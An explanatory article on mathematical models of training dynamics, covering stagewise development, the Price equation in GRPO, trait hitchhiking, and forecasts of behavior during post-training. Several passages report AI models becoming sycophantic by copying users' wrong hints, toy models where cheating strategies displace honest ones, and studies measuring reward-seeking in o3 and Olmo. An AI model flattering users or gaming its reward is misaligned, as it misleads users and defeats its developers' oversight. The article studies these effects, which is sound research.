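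The language-model results came from one seed. The researchers also trained transformers on a simpler task, in which the prompt contains examples of a linear function, using five seeds. The stages came in the same order each time, with slightly different timing. A revised version of the paper, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, reports that other seeds give similar stages in both settings.

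The boundaries between stages depend on choices about checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the slope that counts as flat. The theory behind the coefficient applies to a network at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge this gap and rely on the match between the stages and independent measurements of behavior.

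Their first paper also used essential dynamics, a method borrowed from the study of molecules. They recorded the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs at every checkpoint and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions in which the outputs varied most. Three directions accounted for 78% of the variation. This might suggest that training follows a law in three variables, but random motion can look just as simple. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a long random walk in many dimensions also has most of its variation in the first few components. For a simple walk, the share of the k-th component is 6/(π²k²):

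| Path | First component | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 61% | 15% | 7% | 83% |
| Language model | 56% | 15% | 7% | 78% |
| Linear-function transformer | 65% | 8% | 5% | 78% |

The language model's percentages are close to those of a random walk. A random walk also traces smooth, turning curves when plotted along these components, so turns in the path are weak evidence of stages. Training is not a random walk, since the loss falls and recognizable circuits form, but the small number of components is not evidence for a low-dimensional equation. The attention patterns and behavior are better evidence for the stages, and two of the turns in the language model's path came within about 700 training steps of stage boundaries found with the learning coefficient.

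### Internal measurements before onset

An internal measurement is more useful if it changes before the skill appears. Billa (2026), in *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, compared five such measurements in transformers with 405,000 to 85 million parameters. The networks learned eight tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, at three levels of difficulty. Billa defined the onset of a skill as the point where accuracy first stayed above 10% for five checkpoints in a row.

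The most promising measurement was the effective rank of the network's internal signals on each task. It fell sharply in the first 200 steps and later recovered. For modular arithmetic it fell to about 2 at every model size, perhaps because two dimensions are enough to arrange the numbers in a circle. On the hard tasks, effective rank changed before the behavior emerged in 75 to 100% of cases, depending on model size. The local learning coefficient did not change first in any of 24 comparisons, and the curvature of the loss changed first in only 17%.

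Effective rank changed before the models learned the tasks, but that was not enough to predict when they would learn them. Early in training, it put an easy task before a hard one 88% of the time, but that order is already fairly obvious from the task descriptions. Among easy tasks, it put only 27% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Some pairs of tasks swapped order between model sizes, and effective rank predicted the direction of only 26% of these swaps. The 120 onsets come from one model of each size, so some of the swaps may be due to the random seed rather than model size. Every model also learned every task, so the experiment can't show how often effective rank would give a false alarm.

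The results were weaker for Pythia. Billa measured three of its models with seven sets of prompts, covering skills such as grammar, arithmetic and factual recall. Effective rank again fell early and partly recovered, but it didn't consistently change before the skills did. It changed after them in the 160-million-parameter model, and the results were mixed in the 410-million-parameter model. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, nothing distinctive happened around step 65,000, when arithmetic is known to improve suddenly. Some prompt sets had as few as 16 examples, so noise may have hidden a weak signal.

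Billa also confirmed three phases that Li and colleagues had found in Pythia, in which the internal signals first collapse into fewer directions, then expand, and later compress again. Effective rank could therefore serve as an order parameter for the whole network's phase, but not for a particular skill.

Individual features are more specific candidates. Ge and colleagues, cited by Liu, Sun and colleagues, tracked features through pretraining with sparse dictionary learning, which splits a network's internal signals into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They used a version called a crosscoder, which analyzes several checkpoints together to follow the same feature over time. If a feature strengthened before the skill that depends on it, its strength could be a variable in an equation. Because the grokking experiments produced false alarms, a test of this would need to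 include runs in which the skill never appears.

### What an equation could predict

The table of stages above records what happened in one run and when. None of these checkpoint studies provides an equation for those stages. Such an equation would have to give the rate at which the induction heads strengthen, based on the network's current state, and then predict when stage 4 begins in a new run.

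The most realistic target for now is the order in which skills of clearly different difficulty appear, because this order is fairly stable across model families. The average onset for a given model size is a harder target because some runs end before the skill appears. Averaging only the runs where it does appear would make small models look faster than they are.

A more complete target is the distribution of onsets. Let S be the fraction of seeds that have not yet learned the skill, and h the chance per step that one of them learns it. Then

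dS/dt = −h(t)S

This is also a one-variable equation, but it describes a population of runs instead of a single network. Runs that never learn the skill remain in S. If h were constant, the onset times would be as spread out as in the earlier model of escape over a barrier. If each attention head had an independent chance of learning the skill, h would grow in proportion to the number of heads. According to the plain-language account of the Pythia study, onset is probably not random at each step, and its timing is due to the starting weights. If so, the equation can still describe the population, but h would reflect differences between seeds instead of chance events during training.

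Ten seeds are too few to estimate this distribution well. If seven of ten models learn a skill, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 35% to 93%. Even if all ten learn it, the true share could be as low as 69%. Estimating the share to within 10 percentage points can take about 100 training runs, which is practical for small models but very expensive for large ones.

An equation should also predict how an intervention changes when each skill emerges, and explain why it speeds up one skill but not another. Baherwani and colleagues briefly trained models with 160 million parameters on artificial sequences before training them on text. This tended to speed up learning to repeat earlier words, but did not consistently speed up learning to continue numbered lists. The researchers used only four seeds, too few to measure these shifts reliably.

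## Reinforcement-learning experiments that account for changes in behavior

After pretraining, developers train a language model further in a stage called post-training. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Even when the score covers only one thing, such as whether the final number is right, other behaviors can change too. The observables in this section are the average levels of such behaviors, or traits.

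Most of the experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. PPO, an older method, needs a separate model to estimate how well the language model should do. GRPO instead compares answers to the same question with each other, as *Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution* (2025) explains. The model writes a group of answers to each question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, the right answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all eight score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

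### The Price equation

In 1970, George Price published a formula for how the average of a trait changes in an evolving population. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same formula for reinforcement learning, with question-and-answer pairs in place of organisms. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) applies it to learning algorithms more generally.

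Let s be a question-answer pair's score on some trait, such as 1 for a polite answer and 0 for any other. The trait level T is the average of s over the model's answers to a fixed set of questions. A training step multiplies the probability of each pair by a factor ω, which is above 1 for answers that become more likely. The average of ω over the old model's answers is 1, because the probabilities add up to 1 before and after the step.

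The new trait level is an average over the new model's answers. Weighting the old model's answers by ω gives the same number, so T(t+1) = E[ω s(t+1)], where E is an average over the old model's answers. If Δs is the change in a pair's own score, then

ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] + E[ωΔs]

Since ω averages 1, the first two terms are the covariance of ω and s, and the result is the Price equation:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

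The first term, selection, is positive if the answers that became more likely had above-average scores. The second term, transmission, covers changes in the score of a given answer.

Transmission is zero for any trait that a fixed judge can score from the text alone. For example, the same answer is equally flattering whichever checkpoint wrote it, so Δs is zero for every pair. If the score comes from the network's internal signals, however, Δs can be nonzero because training can change how the network represents the same text.

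Suppose a model gives long answers 20% of the time and short ones 80% of the time, and a training step multiplies the probability of long answers by 1.04 and of short ones by 0.99. With s = 1 for long answers and 0 for short ones, E[ωs] is 0.2 × 1.04 = 0.208 and E[s] is 0.2. The covariance is the difference, 0.008, so the share of long answers rises to 20.8%.

Suppose an internal feature has a value of 0.9 on long answers and 0.1 on short ones, averaging 0.26, and the same step also lowers its value on long answers to 0.85. Selection adds 0.0064 to the average and transmission subtracts 0.0104, so the average falls by 0.004. Someone who tracked only the average might wrongly conclude that training had made long answers rarer.

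### Traits that the reward ignores

A trait can spread without earning any reward itself. In the example, suppose that long answers are right 60% of the time and short ones 40%, and that the reward depends only on being right. The step multiplies the probability of every right answer by 1.14 and of every wrong one by 0.89:

| Type of answer | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Long and right | 12% | 13.7% |
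| Long and wrong | 8% | 7.1% |
| Short and right | 32% | 36.5% |
| Short and wrong | 48% | 42.7% |

Long answers gain 0.8 percentage points because a larger share of them are right than of short answers. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. If training continues in the same way until every answer is right, long answers will make up 12/(12 + 32), or about 27%, of all answers, and their share will then stop growing.

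Soubki and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in a table of 512 questions with 16 possible answers each, which is small enough to calculate every probability exactly. They gave each answer a hidden quality that determined its chance of a reward, and a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. GRPO made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, although the reward was the same in both cases.

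The table also shows how the Price equation's accuracy depends on sample size. The covariance over all 8,192 pairs equals the change in the trait exactly, as it must. Estimates of the total change over the run were off by at most 0.005 when they used at least 64 random pairs per step. With smaller samples, the error reached 0.024.

### Following the user's hints

The larger test of a text-based trait measured sycophancy, here the tendency to adopt the user's suggested answer. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, on arithmetic questions with four answer choices. Most prompts included a hint such as "My guess is B." The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the training condition, and a control condition had no hints. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. Each condition had three seeds,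 and each run had 100 updates. Each update used 16 questions, with eight answers per question.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked the model 512 other questions twice, each time with a different wrong answer as the hint. They calculated how much more often the model chose the first wrong answer when it was the hint than when the second was. This difference is 0 if hints have no effect and 1 if the model always copies them. A model that often makes a particular arithmetic mistake will make it with either hint, so the difference doesn't count such mistakes as copying.

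For the Price estimate, the researchers took answers the model wrote before each update and calculated ω, the ratio of the updated model's probability of writing exactly the same text to the earlier model's probability. They computed a covariance for each version of the hint, subtracted one from the other, and added up the differences over the run. As a check, they measured sycophancy directly on new answers every five updates.

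In every condition, the final estimate, averaged over three seeds, was within 0.016 of the measured change. This gap is no larger than one would expect from sampling, since a single rate near 50% has a standard error of about 0.016 when measured on 1,024 answers, the number used for each version.

The training results were less uniform. When hints were right 75% or 90% of the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in two of the three seeds. At 50%, this happened in only one seed. At 10% and 25%, and in training without hints, the effect of a hint was near zero at the end of training.

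The boundary makes sense because a model that always copies the hint is right as often as the hint is. Copying is therefore better than guessing among four options only if hints are right more than 25% of the time. It is still worse than doing the arithmetic, since models trained without hints answered 99% of the test questions correctly when no hint was present.

### Features inside the network

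Soubki and colleagues also tracked internal features in the model Qwen3.5-2B as it learned to solve arithmetic word problems. They found the features with a sparse autoencoder, which performs the sparse dictionary learning mentioned in the previous section. They chose the five features most positively correlated with reward before training, the five most negatively correlated, and five controls with almost no correlation. They scored each feature on an answer by its highest activation anywhere in the text.

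The researchers measured the features at layer 12 and trained only the layers above it. Training therefore could not change the reading for any given text, so the transmission term was zero. Over 20 updates, the ten correlated features mostly moved in the direction of their initial correlation with reward. The correlation between estimated and measured changes at each step was 0.98, with a slope of 1.02, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This calculation excluded the controls.

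The features changed mostly in about the first three to five updates and then leveled off, while the share of correct answers in training kept rising, from 16% at the start to 63% at the end. Without the first three updates, the correlation between estimated and measured changes was still 0.97, though the slope rose to 1.11. A feature's initial correlation with reward indicated whether the feature would increase or decrease, but not by how much.

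Freezing half the network is rarely practical in ordinary training, so the researchers repeated the experiment with all layers trainable. They compared checkpoints three updates apart (two for the last pair) and estimated both terms of the Price equation. The transmission term was on average 55% as large as the total change for the five features that began with a positive correlation, and 2% as large for the five that began with a negative one.

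For one feature, selection and transmission had opposite signs, as in the example with long answers. Over the first three updates, selection raised the feature's average by about 0.10 and transmission lowered it by about 0.15, so the feature weakened overall even though answers that expressed it became more common. The same pattern appeared in all three runs.

The size of each term was harder to estimate. The model changed so much over those three updates that a few answers with very large ω dominated the averages, making the estimates from 512 answers only about as precise as estimates from 6 to 12 equally weighted ones. The researchers therefore sampled new answers from both checkpoints and scored them directly, without weights. This direct check matched the original signs for this feature in all three runs. For one of the controls, however, the selection estimate changed sign in one run,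 from +0.009 with the original method to −0.042 with the direct check.

### From accounting to forecasting

These results account for changes in behavior after the fact rather than predict them, because Soubki and colleagues need the updated model to calculate ω. The Price equation holds for any update, including a random one. A good match therefore shows that the sampling works, while a poor match would have pointed to a mistake in the code or too few samples rather than a false theory of learning. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as an accounting mechanism and note that forecasting a run requires a closure.

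A simplified version of training shows what is missing. Suppose each answer has a fixed advantage A, and training multiplies its probability by a factor that grows smoothly with A. In suitable units of time,

dT/dt = Cov(A, s)

This looks like an equation of motion, but the covariance also changes during training, at the rate

d Cov(A, s)/dt = E[(A − Ā)²(s − T)]

where Ā is the average advantage. The right side is a new quantity, and its own rate of change involves yet another one. The chain never ends unless some assumption stops it. In the example with long answers, the assumption is that all right answers grow by the same factor, which makes the shares in the table enough to calculate the next step. In a real network, an update based on one question also changes the answers to other questions, and GRPO's advantages depend on what else is in the group.

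*Rate or Fate?* (2026) closes the system by allowing only two types of answer, good and bad. If g is the share of good answers and D is their average advantage minus that of bad answers, GRPO gives

dg/dt = η[g(1 − g)]² D

where η is the learning rate. This resembles the replicator equation, in which a type grows when it earns more than the average. With two types and a constant difference in earnings, the replicator equation is the familiar logistic equation. Here g(1 − g) is squared, which makes a rare behavior much slower to take off. If D stays constant, cutting the starting share from 1% to 0.1% makes the wait to reach one half about nine times as long, compared with 1.5 times under the logistic equation. The two equations could give very different forecasts even if they agreed on which behavior would win.

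Some researchers have made progress by forecasting other quantities, such as reward. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and Singhal, 2026) derives a formula for the reward curve from the equation of a damped spring. The formula accounts for at least 91% of the variation in training reward across three models. But it is fitted to reward, which training targets directly, and reward alone isn't enough to determine how an untargeted trait changes. In the hint experiment, reward could rise because the model gets better at arithmetic or because it copies more often.

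*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) extrapolates a model's weights from an early stretch of training. It finds that one dominant direction in the weight changes accounts for almost all the improvement in reasoning, and that the change along this direction grows linearly during training. The extrapolation made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. In principle, researchers could measure any trait on the extrapolated model, but good reasoning scores do not guarantee that its other traits match those of the fully trained model. A more direct approach is to forecast each behavior from its starting rate and its advantage under the reward, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does with the replicator-type equation covered in the next section.

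Forecasts would also help developers choose interventions. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows an unwanted trait, but they did not test this. Developers could use the Price equation to measure how the trait changed after each penalized update, but not to determine beforehand how large the penalty should be.

### Why identical recipes diverge

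In the hint experiment, runs of the same recipe with different seeds ended up with very different behavior, which is another problem for forecasting. A deterministic equation that starts from the sycophancy rate and the training settings would predict the same outcome for all three seeds. The Price estimate can follow every run because it uses each run's actual updates.

A toy model by the research group Geodesic shows how small differences can grow. The model chooses among three answers, two of which earn the same high reward. Each answer has a raw score θ, and its probability p is proportional to e^θ. Following the average gradient, the score changes at the rate

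dθ/dt = p(r − r̄)

where r is the answer's reward and r̄ is the average reward. The two good answers have the same r − r̄, but the more common one has the larger p, so its score rises faster and its lead widens. Under the standard replicator equation, by contrast, two types with equal rewards keep the same ratio forever.

If the two good answers start out exactly equal, the average gradient keeps them equal. But real training uses a limited sample of answers, so whichever good answer happens to appear more often in the first few updates gains a lead and tends to keep it. Simulated runs from the same starting point spread widely with small batches and high learning rates, and less widely with larger batches and lower learning rates. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a replicator-like equation with random terms for GRPO, in which similar positive feedback leads one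 strategy to crowd out the others.

Geodesic also considers strategies with unequal rewards, such as an honest strategy that solves 80% of tasks and a cheating one that always gets the reward. If cheating starts out rare enough, the model first learns the honest strategy and switches to cheating only after much more training. With the average gradient, this model always reaches the highest-reward answer eventually.

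The same logic suggests that the copying models might eventually have learned to do the arithmetic, which earns more reward than copying, if training had continued past 100 updates. But GRPO could also keep them copying. A model that copies every hint gives the same answer all eight times, so all the advantages are zero and no update pushes it away from copying. It would have to sometimes give a different answer to stop copying. Longer runs would show which happens.

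Geodesic cautions that its toy models don't prove that language models behave this way. However, *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) reports an experiment in which language models showed the same sensitivity to seeds. Zhong trained 60 copies of Qwen3.5-2B with GRPO on the same questions in the same order, and let each copy choose its own reward from 0 to 9. The untrained model always denied having feelings. After training, some copies claimed to have them, one wrote hyphenated nonsense, and another praised its own answers as worthy of top marks. Zhong calls it a toy project, and it is an extreme case because each model set its own reward, so a change in its behavior could change what it rewarded next. Such drift should be more limited when the reward comes from a fixed check of the answer.

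A forecaster may have to predict the share of runs that end up with a trait, as with the onset of skills in pretraining. Three seeds per condition are too few to estimate that share. For example, finding two copiers in three runs is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

### Trait Selection Decomposition

In December 2026, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced a broader framework called Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD). Van der Weij and colleagues at the AI safety organization Apollo Research wrote the paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. TSD quantifies the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. Debates about whether training will produce misaligned models have mostly relied on verbal arguments, and the researchers want measurements that people on different sides can compare and test.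 They report verifying the framework across several training pipelines and models.

TSD also predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training should favor strategies that work across many environments, where an environment is a type of task with its own reward. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will score well and does that. Experiments could show that this prediction is wrong. A decomposition such as the Price equation, by contrast, splits a measured change into parts that add up to it, but doesn't predict what will happen in the next run.

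A simple calculation shows why variety might matter. Suppose each environment has its own shortcut, which starts out 10,000 times as common as a general strategy. Every update multiplies the weight of whatever strategy succeeded, and a whole run adds 12 to the logarithm of the general strategy's weight, because it succeeds everywhere. With K environments, each shortcut is useful in only one of them and gains 12/K:

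| Number of environments | Gain in log-weight for each shortcut | Shortcut's final weight relative to the general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10,000 times as large |
| 2 | 6 | 25 times as large |
| 4 | 3 | 1.2 times as large |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.2 times as large |

The calculation assumes that what the model learns about the general strategy in one environment carries over fully to the others. If none of it carries over, the general strategy also gains only 12/K in each environment and never catches up. Researchers would have to measure how much carries over in real models.

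The forecast also depends on other assumptions. In the table, variety can never make up for a head start of more than a factor of e¹² (about 163,000), because the general strategy gains only 12 in total. In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model of the same question, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate however rare it is at first, and the variety required follows roughly a power law in its starting probability. Both models favor general strategies when training is varied, but their predictions differ for those that are very rare at first, which include some of the strategies that safety researchers worry about most.

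Evidence on whether reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking is mixed so far. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) taught versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried a similar experiment on checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. Neither experiment tests the prediction about variety of environments, since checkpoints from one run differ in how long they have trained. A proper test would vary only the number of environments, keep the starting model and amount of computing fixed, and repeat each setting with many seeds.

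The research agenda and the judgments about how much studying these dynamics can reduce AI risk come only from the paper's Apollo Research authors. According to a note in the paper's announcement, the other authors and their institutions may disagree.

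## Forecasts across large training runs

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how the company Reflection used a one-variable equation to forecast behavior during the post-training of Beam, a language model with about 501 billion parameters. Developers usually train a model on example answers, called supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning. Reflection found that it could tell from the fine-tuned checkpoint which behaviors the final model would show, but that reinforcement learning could make them much more or less common. To forecast the change, the company measured how common each behavior was at the start and how much the reward favored it.

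### From advantages to log-odds

Let p be the behavior's prevalence, the share of answers that show it, and let L = ln(p/(1 − p)) be its log-odds. L is 0 at a prevalence of 50% and about −4.6 at 1%. Under GRPO, each sampled answer pushes the model toward writing similar answers, in proportion to its advantage. Only a share p of the answers in a batch show the behavior, so its log-weight θ, the raw score that sets how likely it is, changes by

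Δθ = k p Ā

where Ā is the average advantage of those answers, and k is a constant that combines the learning rate with other details of the training setup.

Suppose that answers with the behavior score g standard deviations higher than answers without it, measured within a group of answers to the same question. Advantages average zero, so the answers with the behavior have an average advantage of g(1 − p) and the others have −gp. Multiplying each by its share of the batch shows that the behavior's log-weight rises by kgp(1 − p) and the log-weight of the alternatives falls by the same amount. The log-odds are the difference between the two log-weights, so

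dL/dt = 2kgp(1 − p)

Rewritten for p, this has the same form as the two-type equation in *Rate or Fate?*, so rare behaviors are slow to take off. The reason is that the model seldom writes an answer that training could reinforce. In the ordinary replicator equation, by contrast, dL/dt is constant if the advantage is. Under Beam's equation, the time to grow from a starting prevalence p₀ to 50% is

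t = [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)] / (2kg)

With 2kg = 0.1 per step, and a constant dL/dt of 0.1 for the ordinary equation, the waits are:

| Starting prevalence | Steps to 50%, Beam's equation | Steps to 50%, ordinary replicator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,130 | 69 |
| 1% | 1,080 | 46 |
| 10% | 133 | 22 |
| 30% | 36 | 8 |

Part of the gap comes from how the two equations are scaled. Even at a prevalence of 50%, where p(1 − p) is ¼, Beam's equation is four times slower, and a fitted constant would remove that difference. Matching the two speeds at 50% would raise the ordinary equation's wait, starting from 1%, to 184 steps, still only about a sixth of the 1,080 steps for Beam's equation.

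### Rare behaviors

For a rare behavior, the wait in Beam's equation is roughly 1/(2kgp₀), so halving the starting prevalence doubles the wait. This makes the forecast sensitive to sampling error when few answers show the behavior. Reflection measured prevalence and g from a few dozen scored groups. Suppose there were 30 groups of 16 answers, and five of the 480 answers showed the behavior. The 95% confidence interval for its prevalence would run from about 0.3% to 2.4%. The forecast wait would be about 3,000 steps at the low end of that interval and 480 at the high end, compared with 57 and 37 steps under the ordinary equation.

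A behavior with a prevalence of exactly zero never appears under either equation. But a behavior found in none of 480 answers could still have a true prevalence as high as 0.6%, in which case it would reach 50% after about 1,700 steps.

Reflection wanted Beam to decline factual questions it couldn't answer, but the model rarely did so at first, so reinforcement learning had almost nothing to reinforce. The company therefore added examples to the supervised stage, about two thirds of them abstentions and one third correct answers. If such examples raised a behavior's prevalence from 0.1% to 10%, the wait predicted by Beam's equation would fall from about 10,000 steps to 133.

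Abstention also shows why one value of g may not be enough. Reflection gave a correct answer 1 point, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, so abstaining scores higher on average only when the model has less than an even chance of being right. This makes g negative on questions the model usually gets right and positive on questions it usually gets wrong. An average over both kinds could be near zero even while training strongly reduced abstention on the first kind and strongly increased it on the second.

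The equation also implies that rare behaviors are slow to disappear. If the reward penalizes a behavior so that 2kg is −0.1, its prevalence takes about 9,000 steps to fall from 1% to 0.1%, compared with 23 steps under the ordinary equation. So a penalty could keep a behavior from becoming common but still leave traces of it throughout training.

### What the 318 runs tested

Reflection fitted k on one completed run and reused it for the others. For the reward itself, it used a second equation,

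dR/dt = kσ

where R is the average reward and σ is the standard deviation of rewards within a group. Since σ is zero when all the answers in a group score the same, the gain has a ceiling, set by the share of tasks the starting model can solve at least once in several attempts.

Across 318 post-training runs, the equation's predicted gains in the components of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. Predicting from the ceiling alone gave 0.46. Squaring these correlations, the equation accounts for about 62% of the variation in gains and the ceiling for 21%. The predictions are forecasts because the constant came from a single run and the other measurements came from the start of training. However, doubling every predicted gain would leave the correlation unchanged, so it doesn't measure whether the predictions were the right size.

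The result also says little about the long wait for rare behaviors, because the reward equation doesn't have one. Take a task with a pass-or-fail reward and treat success as the behavior. The within-group standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the reward equation gives

dp/dt = k√(p(1 − p))

Success scores one full point above failure, so g is 1/√(p(1 − p)), and the behavior equation gives

dp/dt = 2k[p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

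At a success rate of 50%, learning is half as fast under the second equation as under the first, and at 1% it is about 50 times slower. The 318 runs support the first equation when successes are rare. The reward equation follows from the Price equation if each answer's probability grows in proportion to its advantage, which is the ordinary replicator assumption.

Reflection tested the behavior equation on misbehaviors that its graders could detect. With the same k and measurements from the start of training, the equation predicted whether each misbehavior would grow or shrink under different reward functions. The company used these forecasts to design filters and reward changes that reduced template-heavy answers and unnecessary formatting. These interventions tested the forecasts, but the direction of change depends only on the sign of g, and the ordinary replicator equation would predict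 the same one. The success is therefore good evidence for measuring g in advance, but much weaker evidence for the factor p(1 − p).

The *Beam Model Technical Report* plots some misbehavior forecasts against observations, but it doesn't state how many were wrong or how far off their timing was. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model on the same reward, with a behavior starting at a prevalence of 1% in one copy and 10% in the other. Beam's equation predicts that the 1% copy will take about eight times as long as the 10% copy to reach 50%, while the ordinary equation predicts about twice as long.

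Another gap is that Reflection measured g only at the start, although g can change during training. If the reward depends only on the behavior and the groups are large, g falls from about 10 at a prevalence of 1% to 2 at 50%, because the spread of rewards widens as the behavior becomes more common. If 2kg starts at 0.1, going from 1% to 50% then takes about 1,980 steps, instead of 1,080 with constant g. But g can rise when most of the spread comes from the rest of the task, because the spread shrinks as the model masters those other parts, and the same difference in reward then equals more standard deviations. A behavior's actual usefulness can also change, for example if a template helps a weak model but not a stronger one.

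### Reward as a function of compute

Other forecasts extend a curve from the early part of a run to the rest of it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how a model's pass rate on math problems rises with training compute. They fitted

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the compute spent, R₀ the starting pass rate and A the ceiling. Half the eventual gain has arrived at C_mid, and B sets how steep the rise is. If x is the share of the eventual gain achieved so far, this is the solution of

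dx/d(ln C) = Bx(1 − x)

which is the logistic equation with the logarithm of compute in place of time. With B = 1.7, each doubling of compute multiplies x/(1 − x) by about 3.2.

The table gives the fitted constants for three runs, with compute in GPU-hours. Scout is a larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. The last two columns follow from the constants:

| Run | Fitted up to | Forecast to | A | B | C_mid | Gain achieved by end of fit | Gain achieved by end of forecast |
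|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, standard batch | 8,000 | 16,000 | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 | 90% | 97% |
| 8 billion parameters, large batch | 50,000 | 100,000 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 | 93% | 98% |
| Scout | 16,000 | 45,000 | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 | 90% | 98% |

All three runs closely followed their extrapolated curves. But at least 90% of the gain had already occurred when the forecasts began, so they mainly predicted that little would change. In the longest run, the curve predicted a further rise of at most 3 percentage points. For comparison, repeating the standard recipe three times moved the fitted ceiling by up to 1.5 points, and Khatri and colleagues use 2 points as their margin of error.

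The forecast depended on the choice of formula. A power law fitted to the longest run from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a ceiling of 100%, while an S-curve fitted to the same data predicted 64.5%. The actual curve leveled off near 65%. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 74% and left the S-curve's unchanged. Refitting the S-curve to the whole run gave a ceiling of 65.5%.

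The fits usually leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate rises almost in a straight line, so they don't predict when learning will take off. They also need new constants for each training setup. Calculating one part of the network at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%, and the equation doesn't predict this increase.

Some runs broke down altogether. At the standard batch size, training typically deteriorated once 10 to 15% of answers were cut off at the length limit, and a GRPO-based recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. An equation based only on the pass rate can't predict such a breakdown, because two runs can have the same pass rate but very different shares of cut-off answers. Khatri and colleagues recommend monitoring that share as a warning sign.

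Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, made forecasts while the curves were still rising. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with reinforcement learning on math in one run and on math and code in another. They fitted each run's scores up to step 200 and extended the curves to step 350, which nearly doubled the GPU-hours. Besides the S-curve, they tried a law in which the score rises steadily with the logarithm of compute:

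R = R₀ + b ln(C/C_ref)

Here b is the slope and C_ref is the compute at which the fitted line equals the starting score.

On AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, both laws accounted for about 98% of the variation in each run's early scores, so the quality of the fits did not indicate which law would forecast better. The S-curve predicted that scores would level off at 36% for the math run and 47% for the mixed run. The other law predicted gains of 3.9 and 6.6 percentage points, respectively, for each doubling of compute, with no ceiling. During the extra training, the math run's scores followed the steady rise more closely, while the mixed run's math and planning scores flattened, which was closer to the S-curve's forecast.

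The ceilings can also be poorly determined. On coding problems, the mixed run's fitted ceiling was 48.5% when compute was measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% when it was measured in steps. Forecasts were less reliable for coding and planning than for math. Khatri and colleagues had fitted their curves to held-out questions from the training set, where performance is easier to forecast.

Cheng and colleagues also derived both laws from a simplified model in which reinforcement learning shifts probability among strategies the network already has. Both laws approximate the same underlying curve over a short enough range. This explains why both fit well, but it gives no reason to trust either far beyond the data.

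### Loss under a changing learning rate

Pretraining loss is much more predictable, provided that the formula accounts for changes in the learning rate, which alter the shape of the loss curve. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, measure progress by S, the sum of the learning rates at every step so far. S corresponds to elapsed time in gradient flow. Their law is

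loss = L₀ + A S^(−α) − D

D = B Σ (ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ) [1 − (1 + C ηₖ^(−γ) Sₖ)^(−β)]

where ηₖ is the learning rate at step k and Sₖ is the sum of the learning rates since then. The first two terms describe training at a constant learning rate. D is the extra fall in loss from lowering it. Each cut contributes in proportion to its size, and the benefit arrives gradually as training continues.

The law has seven constants, which the researchers fitted to three runs for each model size. Two of the runs lasted 24,000 steps, one with a constant learning rate and one with a smooth decline. The third lasted 16,000 steps and had a single sudden drop. The law then predicted whole loss curves for schedules it had not been fitted to, and for runs of 72,000 steps:

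| Model size | Average error in loss | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million parameters | 0.0039 | 0.9975 |
| 100 million | 0.0038 | 0.9982 |
| 400 million | 0.0053 | 0.9971 |

Runs of the smallest model with different seeds had a standard deviation of about 0.001, roughly a quarter of the average error. Accuracy declined at higher learning rates. Doubling the peak rate reduced R² to 0.9940, even after refitting.

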